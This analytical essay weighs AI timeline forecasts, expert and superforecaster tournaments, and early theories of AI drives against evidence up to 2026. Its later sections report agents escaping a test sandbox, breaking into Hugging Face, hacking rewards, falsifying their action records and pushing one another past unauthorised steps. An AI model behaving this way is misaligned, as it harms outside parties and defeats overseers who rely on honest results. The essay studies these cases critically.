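The best-known forecasters have moved their dates both closer and further away, although people who follow these forecasts often have the impression that the dates move in only one direction. The table gives medians for several milestones, which are not interchangeable.

| When stated | Who | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | Early 2050s |
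| 2021 | Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2029 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Mid-2024 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| February 2026 | Lifland | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |

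Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved earlier between 2021 and 2024, then later during 2025. By August 2026, he and his colleagues had moved theirs slightly earlier again. Forecasters should revise in either direction as evidence comes in, but this makes it harder to decide which forecast to score. Someone who names 2027, 2028 and 2029 at different times can't later take credit for whichever turns out to be right. Metaculus users' median date for a weaker version of general AI was August 2028, four years before their median for the stricter version, so a good part of the disagreement about dates is about what counts as general AI.

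The August update used a new method based on coding uplift. Its target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the simple version, the forecaster takes the current uplift, subtracts one to leave only the AI's contribution, and assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 at the target. The contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

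log₂(19/1) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was about the lowest plausible value for the current uplift, and starting from there gives spring 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. Combining that with a doubling time of three and a half months, which is about what their surveys imply, gives the middle of 2027.

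Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods and used them in the same larger model. They said they had tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs but might have been biased anyway, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before choosing his. A third member of the team, Brendan Halstead, thought the combined model too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

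Sceptics have also published forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 and that AI would still not be meaningfully self-improving. Publishing these predictions was fair-minded, but "meaningfully" is open to interpretation, much like "frequently" in AI 2027. Some judges would count Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research as meaningful self-improvement, and others would not.

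The AI Futures Project's own dates have also become harder to score. Its forecasters used to be unclear about whether they were predicting what would happen or what could happen if nobody slowed AI down. Since August 2026 they have forecast only what could happen without a slowdown. This is more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but if governments or companies do slow it and the automated coder arrives late, the delay won't show that the forecasters were wrong.

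## How experts and superforecasters compared on AI questions

Yudkowsky, Cotra and Kokotajlo mostly chose their own questions, so it is hard to say how well other people would have answered them. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions about AI and other subjects to 169 specialists and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

### How the tournament worked

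The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, had led the research that first identified superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that ordinary people in that earlier research had matched or perhaps beaten experts in some fields. The questions in that research were mainly about politics and economics over the next year or two. The XPT's organisers wanted to know how superforecasters would do on technical subjects, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold any particular view of the distant future.

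The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some summaries swap the two figures. In the first of four stages, they made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, where they read one another's reasons, argued about them and revised their own forecasts. The organisers hoped that this persuasion tournament would bring the experts and superforecasters closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that it mostly didn't, so the two groups' forecasts are still worth comparing.

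Some questions were about events as late as 2100, too far off for prizes to depend on the outcomes. For these, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. This is meant to make participants think hard about the question themselves, because they have to predict the considered opinion of a capable group. The organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate short-run forecasts. The accuracy results come only from short-run questions, which the institute could score against what happened.

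The tournament asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, according to a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since specialists have less reason than superforecasters to spend months on a forecasting contest.

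Some participants were unimpressed by the discussion. One recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions (the figure of 172 presumably counts each date in a question separately). He wrote, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, that he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

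### Who counted as an expert

An expert in the XPT was not necessarily a member of the AI safety community. The organisers wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts assessed the hundreds of applicants on their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 80 people selected were 32 experts on AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 experts on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

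The institute treated people as domain experts only on questions in their own field, so the domain experts on AI came from those 32. If they dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of them finished. The organisers said the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he met only a small fraction of the participants.

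Many of the experts had some connection to effective altruism. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11%. These percentages cover all 80 experts, so the shares among the AI experts could differ. Neither measure requires close involvement in the community, since someone can go to one meetup out of curiosity, and 200 hours is about four hours a week, which could include work on other risks such as nuclear weapons.

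The superforecasters weren't a clean control group either. McCluskey, one of them, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people considered recent AI advances mere hype. If reading LessWrong made him a better forecaster, it also improved the superforecasters' score.

A fair test of the AI safety community would compare its members with other AI researchers, but the label "domain expert" covers both groups. Grouping participants by their views on AI risk comes closer to that comparison. Karger and colleagues found that participants strongly convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The tournament's original report, as quoted by a commenter on the institute's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and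 least concerned about AI.

The domain experts' results are a reasonable guide to how well people who knew something about AI could forecast it. They are only a rough guide to the AI safety community's forecasting, because they don't show whether its members did better or worse than the other experts.

### The AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute published its study of short-run accuracy in September 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results, as listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH and MMLU are the mathematics and multiple-choice tests from Steinhardt's 2021 forecasts, and QuALITY tests whether an AI can answer questions about long passages. The last column uses the logarithmic score and treats each result as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

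| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Bits in the experts' favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.5 |

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but were still surprised by all four. Forecasting 50% each time would have led to a total penalty of 4 bits, compared with 9 for the experts and 15 for the superforecasters.

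Both groups had some warning, because Minerva's unexpectedly high score on MATH came out as the tournament was starting. Participants had until the end of October to take it into account.

Two leading figures in the AI safety community had forecast almost the same olympiad event some months earlier. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano's forecast was about as good as the experts' and beat the superforecasters' by 1.8 bits, while Yudkowsky's beat the superforecasters' by at least 2.8 bits. This comparison covers only one question and two people, but both men wrote down their forecasts in advance and had less recent information than the XPT's participants.

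When AI progresses faster than forecast, those who expected more progress score better, whatever their reasons. A researcher who had carefully studied scaling and an enthusiast who believed press releases uncritically would both have outscored a sceptic. The experts' lead shows that their probabilities were better, but not which of their beliefs or habits made them better.

If progress had been slow, the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters, but by a smaller margin. For example, if no AI had won gold at the olympiad, they would have gained only 0.1 bits, because the experts also thought this was the more likely outcome.

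### Why four results are not four tests

If the four results were independent, their 6 bits would favour the experts' probabilities by about 65 to 1. But the results had much the same cause. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are written tests, and a better language model tends to do better on all three. The olympiad is another test of mathematics, and the systems that reached the gold standard in 2025 were also language models.

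McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That suspicion would have lowered their probabilities for all four results, so the forecasts also had a common cause.

With a correlation of 0.5, the rough correction for correlated questions counts four results as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6 independent ones. At 1.5 bits each, they provide 2.4 bits of evidence, or odds of about 5 to 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the odds fall to a little over 3 to 1. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody can measure them from four results, but any plausible value gives odds well below 65 to 1.

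In the extreme case, AI progress from 2022 to 2025 can be treated as a single event, to which the experts gave about a 25% chance and the superforecasters about 10%. One surprise of that size doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. The superforecasters look worse, but a 10% event is not very surprising.

Another problem is that early results on questions about when an AI will reach a milestone tend to favour people who expect fast progress. The olympiad question was about the year in which an AI would win gold, so the institute could settle it by mid-2025 only because an AI won early. The XPT also included a question about when an AI would pass a particular Turing test, and the median answers were 2045 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. That question stays out of the tally until an AI passes. The questions about the other three tests don't have this bias, because they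 were about scores at fixed dates.

In 2023, Astral Codex Ten identified another early miss by the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. A leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. This also favours the experts, although the miss is another consequence of the AI boom.

The original XPT report found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030, which seems to contradict the table. Both findings could be right if the groups had similar central estimates but the experts gave more probability to rapid progress in the first few years. Or both groups may have expected AI to have nearly mastered the tests by 2030, leaving little to disagree about.

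### Accuracy on all subjects

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

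The two groups nearly tied partly because many questions were easy to answer from past data. Astral Codex Ten noted that they tended to agree where such data existed, for example on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, so those questions did little to show which group forecast better. The groups differed more on things that had never happened before.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, experts expected a capacity of 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

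Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Each field had its own experts, but people who work on a technology, or worry about it, may generally expect more from it than outsiders do. If so, the AI experts may have been more accurate partly because they had chosen a field that then advanced quickly. Two technologies are far too few to establish this, and the AI experts may have understood their subject better.

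The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Predicting no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. But the overall result is a reason for caution about relying on an individual's judgment across many subjects.

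The median of a group's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. Taking the median helps because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but it can't correct an error that nearly everybody shares, as seems to have happened with underestimating AI.

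These results give no general reason to prefer the experts to the superforecasters, or the reverse. On AI in particular they favour the experts, by perhaps 3 or 5 to 1. (Accuracy in the short run was also almost unrelated to participants' estimates of extinction risk.)

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The experts will outscore the superforecasters by 3.2 bits if he has, a wider margin than on the olympiad question, and will trail them by 0.1 bits if he hasn't.

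### The panel that followed

In the summer of 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its experts, like the XPT's, are not a sample of the AI safety community. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. Fast progress would therefore count against the panel and in favour of those who predicted it, including many in the AI safety community.

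The clearest check so far comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of them, reaching the level expected for 2030 several years early. The 2026 figure will therefore be at least 33%, more than double the median expert's forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

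A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. AI's overall ability had therefore grown less than the jump in the top score suggests. Luck also matters with so few problems, since five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast of the score was clearly wrong, but how badly they had misjudged the underlying ability is less clear.

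On this test, at least, experts continued to underestimate AI even after the same mistake by two earlier groups of forecasters, Steinhardt's in 2021 and the XPT's in 2022, had become public. That makes it harder to attribute all of the underestimation to bad luck. Most of the panel's other forecasts for 2026 cover topics such as hiring and data centres, and the institute can't score them until the year is over.

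Forecasters closer to the AI safety community have recently overestimated progress on some measures. The AI 2027 team and respondents to the survey that Lifland helped run both expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than AI systems reached. These errors can't be compared directly with other forecasters' underestimates, because the tests were different. Together, though, they suggest that progress will be somewhat faster than the median expert expects and somewhat slower than AI 2027 described.

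The forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard programming problems by 2030, so some members of the panel were much less surprised than the median expert. The institute plans to identify the most accurate members and find out what they believe about other subjects.

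The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. That forecast may be tested early, because in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept that the result meets the question's terms, panel members who gave more than 60% will score better than the median expert, who will have been right but not very confident.

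In the late 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, but where they disagreed, the experts still tended to predict more progress. A later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon. Those forecasts may be difficult to score because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level when the forecasts came out.

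## Predictions about how advanced AI would behave

The test scores forecast in the XPT bear on when powerful AI will arrive, but the harm it does depends on what it tries to do. Two of the six steps in Lifland's estimate concern AI's aims. He gives a 75% probability that aligning advanced AI will be hard and 90% that misaligned systems will seek power. If AI systems had grown much more capable without any sign of such behaviour, those probabilities would look too high, however well he had forecast benchmarks.

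Writers close to the rationalist community were making predictions about AI behaviour by 2007. They gave no dates or probabilities, so scoring the predictions in bits would require inventing numbers. Readers can still judge whether a prediction was specific enough to fail, whether people who rejected the writers' argument would have expected the same thing, and whether the behaviour had the cause the writers gave. The cause matters because two systems can cheat for different reasons, and perhaps only one of those reasons will grow stronger as AI improves.

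### What Omohundro and Bostrom predicted

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known early prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". The published paper, Omohundro (2008), opens by predicting that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

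He reasoned that a robot can't win chess games while it is switched off, and that more resources help with almost any goal, including chess. In a March 2008 conference talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He also said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to work around.

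Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. The aims he listed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

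Bostrom was more careful than Omohundro. He disliked the word "drive" because people can have a good instrumental reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He accepted that an agent might not gather resources if it lacked easy ways to use them or faced rivals as powerful as itself. He also thought a program that could make exact copies of itself might have little reason to protect any one copy.

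In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI could exploit a flaw in its stated goal. He called this "perverse instantiation", which *Superintelligence 12*, part of a LessWrong reading group on the book, explains as an AI doing what people ask, but in an unforeseen and destructive way. An extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. The AI gives helpful answers and earns money until it is intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

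Omohundro also predicted that capable agents would act as if maximising one consistent goal, a claim based on what is called the coherence argument. His example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay $10 for each move she prefers, a full circuit costs her $30 and leaves her where she started. He cited a theorem from economics that an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it gave each outcome a number for how desirable it is, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. He argued that competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all of its own.

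### Exploiting a flawed goal

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the system's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about a decade earlier, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

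Language models now do more elaborate versions of this. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. OpenAI reviewed one of its own training runs and found that the training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files or grading code, and that these attempts had become more common as training went on.

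The most serious case became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public models have. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat.

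Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agreed about the cheating but was more precise about the motive. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours. They expected the scorer to check their method too, so they looked for information about how it worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

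The investigators inferred these motives partly from the reasoning the models write out before acting. That reasoning may be incomplete, but it is more direct evidence of motive than the actions alone.

Omohundro described the problem well in his 2008 talk. If a chess robot counts its wins in an internal register and its goal is to maximize that number, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. The abstract of his paper predicts that almost all systems will protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption", but the OpenAI agents put a great deal of work into corrupting the scorer. Omohundro's theory allows for both behaviors, because a system whose goal is to win will protect an accurate scorer, while one whose goal is a high score may corrupt it. He didn't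 say which kind of system training would produce.

The broad prediction that AI would exploit flawed goals was right, but many people who trained AI systems expected the same. Suppose a reader of Omohundro would have put the chance of language models gaming their graders by 2026 at 95%, and an engineer who remembered the boat race would have put it at 85%. The reader's forecast then scores only 0.16 bits better than the engineer's. The outcome counts more heavily against anyone who thought a system able to understand its instructions would simply follow them.

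The agents pursued a measurable substitute for what people wanted, which is roughly the cause the early writers had in mind. But the flaw came from training rather than from a badly worded goal of the kind Bostrom described. OpenAI's agents could tell what the task was meant to be and tried to make it look as though they had done it that way.

### Seeking access and resources

The incident is also the best evidence for instrumental convergence so far. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the whole group. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Omohundro had said that his chess robot would, among other things, break into other machines and take resources, as these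 agents did.

Other items on the lists, such as self-preservation, fit the agents' behavior less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the others information, and agents acting as recruiters pressed those with little budget left to volunteer too. Bostrom had allowed, however, that software with many copies might not care much about any one copy.

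The agents were also poor at protecting their goals. Bostrom considered goal protection "in a sense even more fundamental than survival", because an agent that lets others change its goals will stop working towards the ones it has now. OpenAI found that its agents often adopted goals from one another with little suspicion. When one agent stopped after recognising that an action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Bostrom was writing about far more capable systems, so this behaviour is weaker evidence against his thesis, and the agents' resource seeking is also weaker evidence for it.

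Omohundro's chess example failed if he meant ordinary chess programs, which have beaten the best human players for decades without any of them resisting being switched off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, read him as writing about "AIs of the kind we already have" and dismissed the idea. His wording partly supports this reading, since he told his audience that the argument covered every system discussed at the conference. But he also limited it to "sufficiently powerful" systems and never said how powerful that was, so the behavior of chess programs can't disprove his claim.

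The Utrecht post shows that the prediction was controversial, so its partial success is stronger evidence than the success of the prediction about reward hacking. If a believer would have given a 50% chance that by 2026 agents would break into an outside company's systems to gain access, and a doubter 10%, the incident favours the believer by 2.3 bits. The 50% is probably too high, because Ajeya Cotra titled her account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was one of the three investigators, and her long-range AI forecast had appeared in 2020. If the believer would have given 20%, the difference falls to 1 bit.

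A doubter could also explain the incident without instrumental convergence. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, so they were applying the skill being tested to the wrong target. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages were a side effect of training models to work in teams. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers, a motive that isn't on Omohundro's or Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company wrongly saw the problem as mostly prosaic.

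Even so, in much of their written reasoning, the agents sought access because it would help them pass, as predicted. The incident can't test the claim that agents with very different goals would behave alike, because nearly all of these agents had the same goal. The philosopher Gallow tests that claim theoretically in *Instrumental Divergence*, by working out which choices instrumental rationality would favour for agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's desires. Bostrom predicted the second tendency, but the OpenAI agents' behaviour supported it less than any of his other predictions.

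### Good behaviour in tests

Bostrom made another prediction about tests, called the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it behaves cooperatively, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough to get its way, it turns on people without warning. In his story, researchers test the AI carefully in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and get only good results.

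In 2026, OpenAI's agents misbehaved during the sandbox test itself and wrote down their reasons. The company also says that its models' reward hacks have become more complex as the models have become more capable, the opposite of the reassuring trend in Bostrom's story.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed with Bostrom. According to LessWrong's page on the *Treacherous Turn*, he argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because maintaining a web of lies gets complicated. Others called his scenario a "sordid stumble". The OpenAI incident looks more like a stumble than a careful deception, but it isn't a clear success for Goertzel, because he had also given a reason to expect the agents to have acquired better values.

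The agents did use some deception. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained some successful falsification. In every case they saw where an agent explained its reasons, it was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The summary of METR's report describes a different case, from one of Anthropic's system cards (documents that developers publish about new models). In that case, an agent considered how human reviewers would see its work and widened a margin of error to make a cheated answer look plausible.

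OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how training or testing works, with the aim of scoring well. A system capable of a treacherous turn would have to reason this way, so the evidence supports one part of Bostrom's prediction. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not infer that they were waiting for a chance to take over.

The treacherous turn is also the hardest of these predictions to score, because an AI might behave badly until it is clever enough to hide its intentions, and then behave well. Both kinds of behaviour fit the theory about equally well, so neither is more than weak evidence for it. Bostrom's argument may still be correct, and he had a reason for warning people not to rely on good test results.

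### The coherence argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the coherence argument proves much less than people had assumed. A reply on LessWrong, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces his case to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. Maximising a utility function therefore doesn't show that a system has goals in the worrying sense.

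The first premise sounds false but is easy to prove. Take a robot that does nothing except twitch, and write *h*\* for the complete history of what it does. Define its utility function as

*u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches gets the highest possible utility if its utility function rewards exactly those twitches. No trader can take money from it, since it wants nothing a trader could offer. An observer can call any sequence of actions coherent after the fact in this way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point.

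People who use the coherence argument usually have in mind more ordinary utility functions, which depend on things like money, chess games or paperclips. With that restriction, the argument has some content, but it requires a separate reason to believe that AI systems will care about such things. That reason has to come from how developers train them, not from the theorem. Shah later accepted that the claim has more content if it covers what a system would have done in other circumstances, but he still thought that coherence arguments alone do not imply a risk from AI.

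Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker version, in which the arguments don't prove that an advanced AI must have goals but give a reason to expect pressure in that direction. This is more plausible but much harder to test, because the pressure could exist and still be outweighed by stronger ones. Bostrom had already doubted in 2012 that the pressure would be very general. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

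The 2026 evidence offers little support for the coherence argument. OpenAI's agents were extremely persistent, and some kept going for days after they had the right answer. But the company wrote that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and drifted from their tasks into the group's projects. A group can be incoherent even if each member is consistent, but in this case individual agents also changed their aims.

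Other views explain the persistence at least as well. Reinforcement learning rewards success on long tasks, so it favours systems that keep trying, whether or not their preferences are consistent. Omohundro expected the change to come from an AI examining and correcting its own structure, whereas OpenAI describes a training process in which developers get more of a behaviour by rewarding it. The agents' behaviour doesn't refute the coherence argument, which was mostly about more advanced systems, but so far it is very weak evidence for it.

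### Knowing what people value and caring about it

The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary language models, which turned out to be good at interpreting what people mean. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. You wish for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it showed no sign of misinterpreting requests in this way, and some people concluded that MIRI's writers had been wrong about how hard alignment would be.

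MIRI's writers replied that their critics had misunderstood the argument. The writers said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. They thought the difficulty was making it care about them, because a system could understand a request exactly and still do something else.

Matthew Barnett made a narrower criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He agreed that MIRI never expected AI to be ignorant of human values, but argued that its writers had described two hard problems. The first was to produce a function, in a form people could use, that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. The second was to make an AI maximise that function. Building an AI that understands human values doesn't by itself solve the first problem, because the AI might lie or stay silent about them. But GPT-4 usually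 gives reasonable answers when people ask about them, so Barnett thought the first problem was turning out to be much easier than MIRI had suggested.

The early texts he quotes support both sides. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. These passages are about getting the objective right and are hard to read as only about making a machine care.

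MIRI's technical agenda supports the other reading. It warned that building a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" is not enough, because the system must also pursue them. It gave the example of people, who don't give up contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

*The genie knows but doesn't care*, an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, shows how the two problems fit together. He expected programmers to write the AI's goal while it was still too simple to understand them, with "no ghost in the machine" to interpret their words. Later the AI would fully understand what they had meant but still pursue what they had written. His argument assumes, much as Yudkowsky did in his debate with Hanson, that programmers would write a goal into a small program that then improves itself.

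The evidence went against MIRI on the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 a LessWrong user wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." If he meant it fairly literally, he expected little time between a machine that understood English well and one that could take over the world, which would leave people almost no chance to use the earlier machine to control the later one. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Their expectation was specific enough to be proved wrong, and safety researchers can now use capable language models in their work, which the early writers hadn't counted on.

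How useful a language model is as a judge of plans depends on how hard another system searches for its mistakes. Suppose the model judges as well as a careful person and wrongly approves only one plan in 10,000. An AI that submits a million plans will find about 100 bad ones that pass. Barnett considers it unfair to demand better than human judgment, since Yudkowsky's original essay asked only for the judgments that *you* would make. That is right about the essay, but human-level judgment may not be enough in practice, because AI systems can search persistently for mistakes, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days looking for weaknesses in a scorer.

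The same incident supports the distinction between knowing that something is wrong and caring about it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents understood that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, a reader quoted the case of one agent that decided not to take part.

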